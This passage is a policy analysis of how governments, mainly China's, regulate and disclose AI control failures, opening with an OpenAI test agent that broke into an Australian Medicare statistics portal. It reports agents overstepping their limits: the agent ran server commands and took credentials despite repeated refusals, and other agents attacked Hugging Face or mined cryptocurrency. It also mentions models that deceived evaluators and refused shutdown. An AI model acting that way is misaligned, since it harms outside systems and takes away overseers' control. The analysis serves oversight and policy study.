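The model was experimental and not intended for release, and it lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI had asked it to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. It was supposed to use published statistics but had difficulty getting the information, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

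Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. It found that it could run commands on the server through the public page without a password. It read program files and settings, and wrote a small test file. According to bzh.life, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said that the system had repeatedly refused the agent, which "did not take no for an answer".

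This was a control failure, but it did little direct harm. The portal held totals and averages, not patients' records, and nothing suggests that the agent stayed in the system afterwards.

OpenAI found the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of training and test runs after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It attributed the further delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman in early September, but that the government received no formal notice until a week later. OpenAI emailed the notice at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September to a mailbox that Services Australia, which runs the portal, keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public.

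The government then added delays of its own. Services Australia's staff saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the impact as low and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. An adviser had suggested briefing the institute, giving the reason that "we will get asked when they were advised".

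Officials also worried about the news getting out. On 18 September a member of the responsible minister's staff asked whether OpenAI would announce the breach. Services Australia's security chief replied that he would ask the company to agree not to publish anything "without mutual agreement". He may only have wanted time to secure the system, but Guangdong health officials could have given a similar reason for withholding news of SARS in 2003.

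Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted it should have handled its response better. The earlier September email had reported no evidence that the model accessed any credentials, such as passwords or access keys, but the new statement said it had retrieved some. OpenAI also listed activity involving three more Australian agencies, though the agents seem to have downloaded only public material from one of them.

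OpenAI had no specific legal duty to report any of this. *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí* ("Australia tightens oversight of artificial intelligence"), in the Czech magazine Computertrends, notes that companies could decide whether to disclose such incidents, and that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome a duty to report them. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

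In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an AI review. It published the recommendations but not the review's findings. One recommendation was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that accepting the recommendation did not itself create a duty to report or set a start date. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027.

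A company based in a democracy and a democratic government both hesitated to share bad news. But a senator, Fatima Payman, later asked for the correspondence, and the minister released it on 23 November, so anyone can now check almost hour by hour who knew what. The Soviet failure at Sverdlovsk was admitted only after 13 years and a change of regime. Independent institutions make it much harder to keep a failure secret for good, and they let other people learn from it. But the best time to contain a runaway agent is the first few weeks, and in this case those institutions did nothing to shorten the initial delay in sharing the news.

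No comparable Chinese disclosure is known. Alibaba and DeepSeek have described their agents' misbehaviour in research papers, which a company bent on secrecy would not do. However, the papers concern damage and risks to the companies' own systems, and do not give the dates needed to calculate any delay in reporting. The three American cases are known only because somebody eventually disclosed them, so the lack of similar Chinese disclosures could mean either that Chinese agents have broken into fewer outside systems, perhaps because they are worse at hacking, or that Chinese companies have kept quiet about break-ins.

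### China's rules for AI emergencies

SARS led China to build a national emergency management system, which the government is now extending to AI. The country's National Emergency Response Plan, released in February 2025, lists AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that need monitoring and prevention (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Two months later, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should set up early warning and emergency response for AI.

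In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 issued more detailed guidelines for companies that offer generative AI services. A company should form a response team, hold drills and monitor its models' inputs and outputs. If something goes wrong, it should grade the incident on a four-level scale, according to the importance of the service or data, the financial loss and the harm to society. It should then contain the problem, for example by suspending the service or retraining the model, and notify regulators if the incident is significant. Afterwards it should review what happened and update its plans.

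Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China says the guidelines do not mention loss of control. The newsletter's example of an incident at the highest level is AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security, and its example for the next level is a mass leak of sensitive personal data. A company whose agent had copied itself onto somebody else's servers could perhaps report this as a cyberattack, but the guidelines were evidently written with other dangers in mind.

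Separate rules on cyber incidents, in force since November 2025, set the tightest deadlines. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious incident to the authorities, and most other network operators have four. An incident counts as serious if, for instance, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

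Western rules for AI developers allow more time than the Chinese deadlines. Zhang and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will require one within 72 hours of a safety incident. The comparison is not exact, because the Chinese deadlines apply to whoever runs the affected network, while the Western ones apply to the AI's developer.

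A one-hour reporting deadline would have made little difference to a breach like Medicare's. Services Australia could not have reported a breach it did not know about, and the incident might have been too small to qualify because the agent took no personal data. The Chinese rules also send reports to the authorities, who can decide not to tell the public or other countries. The rules therefore do much more to stop a local official from hiding a failure from Beijing than to stop Beijing from hiding it.

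The thresholds could create the same incentive to underreport as the death ceilings. A company that has lost 5.2 million yuan has a reason to leave out 300,000 yuan to get below the threshold, and the local official who receives its report may be glad to accept the lower figure.

Zhang and colleagues would go further, in a paper formerly titled *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. They want regulators to test models for catastrophic risks and to make developers of the most capable models adopt a "frontier safety policy", in which a developer lists dangerous abilities its models might acquire and commits in advance to precautions for each. They also suggest direct channels for developers to alert the authorities, and ask cloud companies to watch for models that are copying themselves and cut off those models' computing power.

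One of its proposals is that investigators carry out a "blameless postmortem" after an incident, looking for what went wrong without punishing the people involved. Software companies already do this because engineers are more honest if they do not expect to lose their jobs. A blameless postmortem is close to the opposite of a death ceiling. But even if a company promises not to punish its engineers, it cannot promise that the party won't. Dismissing the health minister in 2003 may have taught officials that it was dangerous to conceal an epidemic, or only that it was dangerous to be in charge during one.

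The paper focuses more on preventing emergencies than on responding to them, and compares its approach to fire-resistant building codes. It acknowledges that companies might under-report, and that its main proposal would help little once an emergency has begun.

### Whether anyone has used them

The best evidence that Chinese regulators will act on a risk from AI agents is their response to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. China's national cyber emergency centre warned publicly that OpenClaw could misunderstand its user and delete emails or important business data. The industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that the agent might carry out unauthorised operations. A state-backed industry alliance told organisations to monitor it for abnormal behaviour and be ready to shut it down. Regulators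 also moved to restrict its use in state-owned companies and government agencies.

Zhang and colleagues see similarities between this response and the emergency measures they discuss. The response was fast and dealt with a real, if limited, danger that an agent would act against its user's wishes. But officials were giving advice about a risk, which is much easier than admitting a failure. An Austrian programmer created OpenClaw, so warning about it embarrassed no Chinese developer or ministry. The public learned of the restrictions on state bodies from unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters, not from an announcement.

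There is no public record of a Chinese company grading a control failure under the TC260 guidelines, or of a regulator announcing one. Companies may have reported some failures to regulators privately, and such reports would still help contain a failure inside China. Companies' public disclosures are patchy. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results.

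### A disclosure that would count

A good test of Chinese openness would be a failure that embarrassed a leading Chinese developer or the state. Suppose an agent in training at a company in Hangzhou broke into a hospital's network in Malaysia. To pass, the company or its regulator would have to tell the hospital before anyone else exposed the breach. It would also have to say when the breach happened and when the company discovered it, so that outsiders could compare the delay with OpenAI's 12 weeks. The hospital could check the account against its own logs. A private message through the AI-incident channel that the United States announced in September 2026 would also be a good sign, but the public might never hear about it.

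One prompt disclosure could be a showpiece, so regular figures would be more convincing. If China published yearly figures for AI incidents at each level and the losses they caused, researchers could use Fisman and Wang's method to look for a suspicious cluster of incidents just below each threshold. Several years without a serious incident would also be hard to believe in a country that was putting AI agents into every industry.

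If a foreign company found traces of a Chinese AI agent in its systems and published them, Beijing might come under pressure to admit a failure, as Moscow did in 1986. The Soviet government admitted the Chernobyl accident within a day of the alarm at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant because it could not explain away the Swedish measurements. Beijing would find it easier to disown an AI agent's traffic, which could pass through rented servers in several countries and look like the work of ordinary criminals.

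## The rules for China's civilian developers

Good rules could prevent some failures before anyone has to decide whether to admit them. Chinese regulators have written about AI escaping human control since 2024, but mostly in guidance that companies are free to ignore. The binding rules mainly cover what chatbots tell the public. The government is drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, which could be the first binding Chinese rule on what AI systems do by themselves.

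### Three versions of a framework

The main official document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which China has updated every September since it was first published in 2024. TC260, the standards committee that also issued the emergency guidelines, produces it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"), TC260 brought in the CAC's technical centre, research institutes and companies for version 3.0. A Korean commentary in OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* ("China's chilling warning on AI risk"), puts the number of organisations at 26. Some of the companies that the framework is meant to guide also help write it, including Alibaba and Huawei, which worked on version 2.0.

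TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) covers loss of control over AI in one sentence. It lists this risk last, under ethics, just after the risk that AI will upset traditional views on employment and fertility. TC260 wrote that AI might in future acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans".

In version 2.0 of its framework, TC260 added that a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in AI's intelligence could come before a loss of control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes the new wording. The addition matters because a regulator who expects gradual progress can tighten the rules after each small failure, but after a leap, the first failure could be large.

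TC260 also made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a commentary that the principle was meant to guard against runaway risks to human survival. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points to a new appendix whose first requirement is that people keep the final decision at critical stages. TC260 also suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Such a switch could have stopped ROME's cryptocurrency mining as soon as someone noticed it. It would be much less effective against an AI that had copied itself to computers without the switch, which is the scenario TC260 describes.

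TC260 added its warning about self-improving AI in version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026. The warning describes a "self-accelerating trend", The Straits Times reported. According to OhmyNews, the new version also includes expert analysis of real cases, among them models that deceived their evaluators and refused to shut down.

The most practical addition is an appendix on agents. Operators should give each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, and have a person approve risky operations. When they retire an agent, they should revoke its credentials and stop any processes it has left running. OhmyNews compares this to how a company hires, supervises and dismisses staff. These are sensible precautions against failures Chinese companies have already described. For example, ROME, an agent that fixes software, opened a channel from Alibaba's servers to an outside address.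 Agents doing that work rarely need such access.

The phrase "loss of control" (*shikong* in Chinese) is used in several senses, so how often it appears can be misleading. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, finds no established definition of it for AI. It can mean that a machine is not working as its operators want, or that people have lost the ability to steer it. TC260 has also used it for systems that malfunction because of misuse or an outside attack (in version 1.0) and for the spread of knowledge about nuclear and biological weapons to terrorists (in version 2.0).

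Loss of control is one of nearly 30 risks listed in Version 2.0, and Sheehan and Singer say it is unclear how the party ranks them. Version 3.0 includes threats to ideological security, damage to cultural diversity and foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips. TC260 had already listed the export controls in 2024, though OhmyNews calls that item the most notable.

### From guidance to standards

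No version of the framework is binding. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, called version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the voluntary AI framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but expect China to turn its guidance into binding rules much faster.

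The record so far supports them. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and by October 2025 some of those standards were in force. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. However, the first standards to take effect covered the labelling of AI-generated content, which has little to do with loss of control.

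The CAC seems comfortable with this approach. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that, after its rules on generative AI, the regulator did not rush to issue more binding ones and kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates. TC260 can revise guidance within months when the technology changes, but a company in a hurry can disregard it.

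### What Chinese leaders have said

Chinese officials talked about runaway AI before TC260 did. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people had to be able to press a stop button. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that everyone ignores. Both quotations come from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI wants a worldwide halt and chose statements that suggest China would cooperate, so they are not a balanced sample of what Chinese officials say about AI.

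Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time on 17 July 2026. He said there that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control.

The most specific warning came on 1 September from Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters, Wang called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes, get around safety limits and attack real outside systems. There was a recent example of such an attack, as OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. On 15 September the Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun, who had avoided the subject the day before, called for prompt safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI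 Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports.

These statements are not rules, so a company cannot be fined for ignoring them. They still matter because officials look to the top leader for direction. An official at the CAC who wants to test agents more strictly can now quote Xi in support, but so can an official at another ministry who wants agents in every factory, because Xi also wants China to adopt AI quickly.

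A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* judged that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda by the time Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026, but that the government had not settled its position. Experts close to the state have urged it to take the danger seriously. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reports that CICIR, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, warned in May 2026 that loss of control over AI could set off nuclear, biological and financial crises. Xi's speech two months later suggests that the leadership was listening to such warnings, but it does not show what the government would give up to act on them.

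### Testing what a chatbot says

The rule that delayed China's chatbots in 2023 is binding. Companies that offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public must assess the service's security and register it with the authorities if it could influence public opinion. That condition covers almost any popular chatbot.

TC260's 2024 technical requirements show what the assessment measures. They list 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. A company must put at least 1,000 test questions to its model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything to do with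 China.

A model can pass all of these tests without being given a tool to use. The questions test what it writes, and an agent can mine cryptocurrency without writing anything forbidden. The rule also exempts systems that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, so ROME would have been exempt during the training runs in which it misbehaved.

China's first national standards on AI security, completed in 2025, also addressed current harms rather than emerging frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. Sheehan and Singer say the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far has been to control politically sensitive content.

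Still, registration lets the CAC keep a popular service from launching until the company has satisfied it, a power that American regulators do not have. If the CAC wanted to know whether an agent would break out of a sandbox, it could add a test for this to a procedure that every large developer already goes through. The law already gives the regulator much of the power it would need, so the difficult part would be designing a good test.

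### Rules for agents

In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents. It lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and software vulnerabilities. In that list, the phrase probably means an agent going wrong during a task, which is a control failure but not necessarily loss of control. Regulating such failures may be more useful for everyday safety than regulating loss of control, since they are already happening.

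Developers have to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by their agents. A Reuters report carried by NDTV describes the document as guidelines, and a duty to improve would be hard to enforce even if it were binding. If an agent deleted a hospital's records, its developer could argue that it had met the duty because it had been improving its controls all year.

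The policy also says that users should know about the decisions an agent makes by itself and should keep the final say. This works for an agent that books one flight but is much harder when a thousand agents act at once, as OpenAI's did in an attack in July. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* notes that OpenAI did not detect the attack until one of the targets began tracking it, and argues that most AI governance assumes a person can observe, evaluate and intervene. China's policy makes the same assumption.

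TC260 is doing more detailed work. In spring 2026 it published a 90-page report that identifies 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the following one to two years. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) says the report deals mostly with near-term problems, such as data leaks and agents using tools without permission, but also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

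The code of a Chinese standard shows its legal status. GB marks a mandatory national standard, GB/T a recommended one and GB/Z technical guidance. Chinese law forbids companies to sell products or provide services that fail a mandatory standard. China already has a standard for giving agents identities, GB/Z 185-2026, but it is guidance that companies need not follow. China has begun drafting a mandatory standard on agent safety, which Concordia's Brian Tse says would be the first in the world, according to Outlook India.

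How much this helps will depend on the standard's wording. If it only says that agents must be safe and controllable, every company will claim to comply. A stronger version would describe a test. For example, testers could give an agent 10,000 tasks in a sandbox with a deliberate gap in it, tell the agent to stay inside, and fail it if it used the gap more than a set number of times. A company could not pass such a test just by claiming to comply, though it might train the agent to recognise the test.

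A recent rule on AI companions gives some reason to expect a softer version. The CAC's December 2025 draft required a person to take over the conversation in emergencies, such as when a user was considering suicide. The final version, from April 2026, only requires the company to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Concordia AI had expected the government to drop requirements that companies would find difficult to carry out at scale, and having a person approve an agent's risky actions is also difficult at scale. The government does not relax every requirement, though, since the final rule is stricter than the draft about protecting children.

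### Reviewing projects before they start

Registration applies when a product is ready for the public, but developers also face an earlier check under a rule that the industry ministry and nine other institutions completed in April 2026. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they go ahead, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that exception.

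This is the existing rule most likely to catch a failure like ROME's in advance, because it covers research as well as products. A committee could ask whether the training servers need internet access and who will monitor the traffic. However, the committee usually belongs to the organisation whose project it is reviewing, so the first reviewers can be colleagues of the people who want the project approved. An organisation may instead send the review to an outside service centre. That centre is then barred from carrying out the expert review of the same project, which removes one conflict of interest.

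China has no general AI law to unify these rules, and legislative plans in 2025 suggested no hurry to pass one. The government added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law that year, but it created no new duties for developers, according to AI Safety in China. By April 2026, three groups of legal scholars had proposed full drafts of an AI law. The latest, from Nanjing University, is only 13 pages long and leaves most details to later regulations. It would ban some uses of AI, such as large-scale unlawful surveillance, and treat others, such as use in critical infrastructure, as high-risk. That April, two articles in state media argued against a unified law, one because conditions were "not ripe".

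Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, said at a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. Drafting comes after research and usually takes years, so the mandatory standard on agents will probably arrive first.

### What the companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed voluntary safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. The promises resemble those that American companies made to the White House in 2023, and are just as hard to enforce.

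Zhipu made a more demanding promise in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Signatories agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. By the end of 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published such policies, but Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had not. Shanghai AI Laboratory had written one with Concordia, but it is a state laboratory, and most people use other developers' models.

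A company may have a policy it has not published. But outsiders cannot check its conduct against that policy, and its engineers have no published policy to cite when a manager wants to skip a test.

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded eight developers on safety in December 2025. Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D and Alibaba a D-minus. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C-plus, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a careful but secretive company would do badly. The grades suggest that the leading Chinese companies are behind the best American ones on safety practices, but not that they are behind American companies in general. Concordia's tests of the models themselves, repeated in 2026, showed much the same pattern.

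There were signs of change in 2026. Tsinghua CISS reported that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, had spoken publicly about preparing for AI that matches people across most tasks, and had stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Concordia AI reported in September that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages. In October it reported that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had a new safety department and that Moonshot had curbed the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks.

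Releasing a model in stages and limiting hacking mainly help against people who would misuse it. ByteDance's department could do more about loss of control if it can monitor training and has the authority to stop it. If it reports to an executive whose bonus depends on the launch date, it may become another office that checks chatbots for forbidden topics. A product that it visibly delayed would be good evidence that it does more than that.

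### Who could stop a dangerous model

Responsibility for AI is spread over many Chinese agencies. Three of them issued the policy on agents, five issued the rule on companions, and ten issued the rule on ethics reviews. Their goals also differ, since the CAC's main job is to control information, while the economic planners and the industry ministry are supposed to get AI into as many businesses as possible.

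Suppose a state laboratory found that a new agent hid its mistakes from its operators. The CAC could delay its release to the public, but the agent might already be in use at a state-owned power company, where registration does not apply. The industry ministry might think the problem too small to justify a delay. An agency with no responsibility for growth would find it easier to say no, but China has not created one for AI.

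The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) does not fill this gap, because it advises the government and speaks for China abroad, and neither role lets it stop a model's release. Leading Chinese institutions launched it around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). Its leaders include Andrew Yao, who has warned that large models will deceive people once they are intelligent enough, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who said in April 2026 that there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls the association's creation pivotal but adds that it faces substantial challenges at home.

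China's standards also allow developers to commission outside safety assessments. A company that pays for its own assessment can choose a lenient assessor and may be able to withhold a bad result. Assessors also face technical problems. CAICT, the state-backed academy that tests AI models, wrote in January 2026 that safety evaluation was getting harder and that traditional management methods suited AI poorly. Sheehan and Singer thought in late 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind America's.

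Testers in democracies also have little power. Britain's AISI can publish an alarming result, but it cannot stop a company from releasing the model. China could add similar tests to its registration system, which it mostly uses to check content, whereas Britain has no such system.

### Rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union has the strongest binding rules on loss of control itself. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Act's code of practice, which developers may follow to show they comply, lists loss of control as one of four risks they must consider.

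The United States has no equivalent federal law, and NIST's framework is voluntary. Some Chinese experts ask why a country without even a basic federal framework should lead the conversation about AI safety, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. The question is fair, but California, where most of the leading American developers are based, has its own law. Since January 2026, it has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading the control of its developer or user. The plan must also cover models that a company uses only internally.

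| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official permission before launch | In effect, for popular public services | No | No |
| Where loss of control appears | Non-binding framework and the policy on agents | Code of practice that developers can use to comply with the law | The law itself |
| Models not yet released | Ethics review, usually inside the organisation | Risk assessment during development | Published plan must cover internal use |
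| Who sets the safety limits | TC260 and regulators, mainly for content | Developers, with Commission oversight | Developers |
| Main penalties | Keeping a service off the market, or fines under other laws | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

China's government therefore has more power over a launch than the European or Californian authorities, but uses it mainly for another purpose. The European and Californian rules require more of what happens inside a company before launch, where the worst failures of 2026 began. But they have a large weakness, which is that developers mostly choose their own safety limits. A company in California could set itself a very loose limit and do something reckless without breaking the law, although it would have to set that limit publicly.

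A strict Chinese standard on agents could overtake both. It would apply the same limit to every company, and the government behind it can keep products off the market.

### A penalty to look for

Chinese authorities punish AI companies when a rule is specific enough. In September 2025 they concluded a case against a supplier of AI training data. The company had processed faces and other biometric information without first assessing the impact on privacy, and the police penalised it and ordered it to fix the problem, according to Mondaq's *Data Newsletter| Cybersecurity Law Revision Progresses With Expected Hike In Penalties* (2025). There is no publicly known case of Chinese authorities penalising a company because its AI agent acted outside its limits.

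One such case against a leading developer would be worth more than another version of the framework. The regulator would have to name the company, describe what the agent did, cite the rule it broke and say what had to change before the product could return. A penalty for Alibaba or DeepSeek would be more convincing than one for a small start-up, because the government has more to lose by slowing them down. Three months off the market would hurt Alibaba far more than a fine, which a 2025 draft revision of the Cybersecurity Law capped at 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for companies.

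Outsiders could easily miss enforcement that happens quietly. A company whose agent failed a test might delay its launch and blame a shortage of chips. The CAC could make its enforcement visible by publishing each year how many agents it had tested on whether they stay within their limits, how many had failed and how many it had held back. If, two years after the mandatory standard took effect, agents were running in every industry and all the published penalties were still for forbidden content or misused personal data, it would be reasonable to conclude that nobody was enforcing the part about control.

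## Military programmes, Russia and North Korea

Civilian AI rules mostly do not apply to armed forces, in China or in democracies. China's registration system covers services that companies offer to the public, and its cybersecurity and data laws leave military networks and data to the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In November 2026 a UN committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI, co-sponsored by North Korea and others. The resolution expressly excludes military use, according to CNews's *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* ("Russia secures UN adoption of its resolution on AI development").

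The public evidence on military AI consists of procurement notices, military journals, official statements and outside analysis. Procurement notices show what an army wants to buy, but not whether the product arrived, worked or went into use, and they omit secret projects. Journals show what officers and engineers worry about, but their articles are not orders, and an author who complains about poor testing may be asking for a bigger testing budget. Official statements show what a government is willing to promise. Outside analysts combine these sources, but many work for or advise a rival government.

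None of these sources would normally record a control failure. Alibaba's engineers described ROME's cryptocurrency mining in a research paper about the agent, but an army whose agent did the same would have little reason to tell anyone. Stokes (2024) told a US congressional commission that China's military applications of AI were "still shrouded in secrecy". Researchers have since learned much more about what the Chinese army wants from AI, but very little about any failures.

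### What the Chinese army wants to buy

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has done the most detailed work on Chinese military procurement. Its paper *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. Many of the projects were small, with deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. The paper found no requests for major weapons systems.

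The PLA was particularly interested in decision-support systems, which gather information and recommend actions to commanders. One request was for software that would predict events by analysing when, where and how similar events had happened. Another was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues say the PLA sees decision support partly as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. This is worrying because an officer who needs the software's advice is less likely to notice when the advice is bad.

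Outsiders would find it hard to check these findings because the requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues do not cite them individually given how sensitive the documents are.

The PLA also wants the commercial models that civilians use. According to Taiwan News, Reuters found about a dozen tenders from PLA-linked organisations in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and concludes that the PLA is adopting such models. However, the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that some powerful military institutions back DeepSeek while others remain sceptical.

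A report by two US House committees gives more recent examples. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the PLA asked in October 2024 for Zhipu's GLM models to run on a military office network, and in January 2026 for servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. A notice dated 10 July specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a training network on which soldiers practise hacking and defence, and said the model should support "intelligent attack". The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Both committee chairmen are Republicans who want tighter limits on Chinese AI. The committees also had "moderate confidence" that visits to Zhipu by people linked to a military cyber unit indicated a channel between the company and the unit, but the procurement records are more persuasive.

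The cyber range matters most for loss of control. An agent there would have hacking tools on a supposedly closed network, much like the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. If the PLA's range had an unnoticed connection to the internet, an agent could use it to attack outside systems, and the victim could easily mistake this for a deliberate Chinese attack.

### Small models copied from American ones

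Chinese military researchers have also trained models on the output of American ones, a method known as distillation. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that describe such work. According to the Ukrainian news site Головне в Україні, a PLA unit linked to military intelligence could not put secret material into a foreign model, so it had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write short descriptions of computer code. The unit then used these descriptions to train a Chinese model that could work inside military networks.

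Other teams shrank models to fit on weapons. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology compressed an image-processing model so that a drone could navigate and help select targets without a radio link. The Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on battlefield hardware during a simulated naval operation.

Anthropic warned that distilled models may lose the safeguards of the originals. That is a concern for an armed drone, which might fire on a fishing boat with nobody able to call it back. But distilled models usually learn only some of the larger model's abilities, and a drone's small image model could not plan an escape or copy itself across the internet. A control failure could kill people, but it would end when the drone crashed or ran out of power.

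### Commanders who do not trust the software

Chinese military writers have openly discussed the dangers of unreliable AI. CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* surveyed 59 articles that Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022. Many of the writers feared that untrustworthy AI could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on Chinese forces. They also seemed worried that the PLA's standards and testing were not robust enough.

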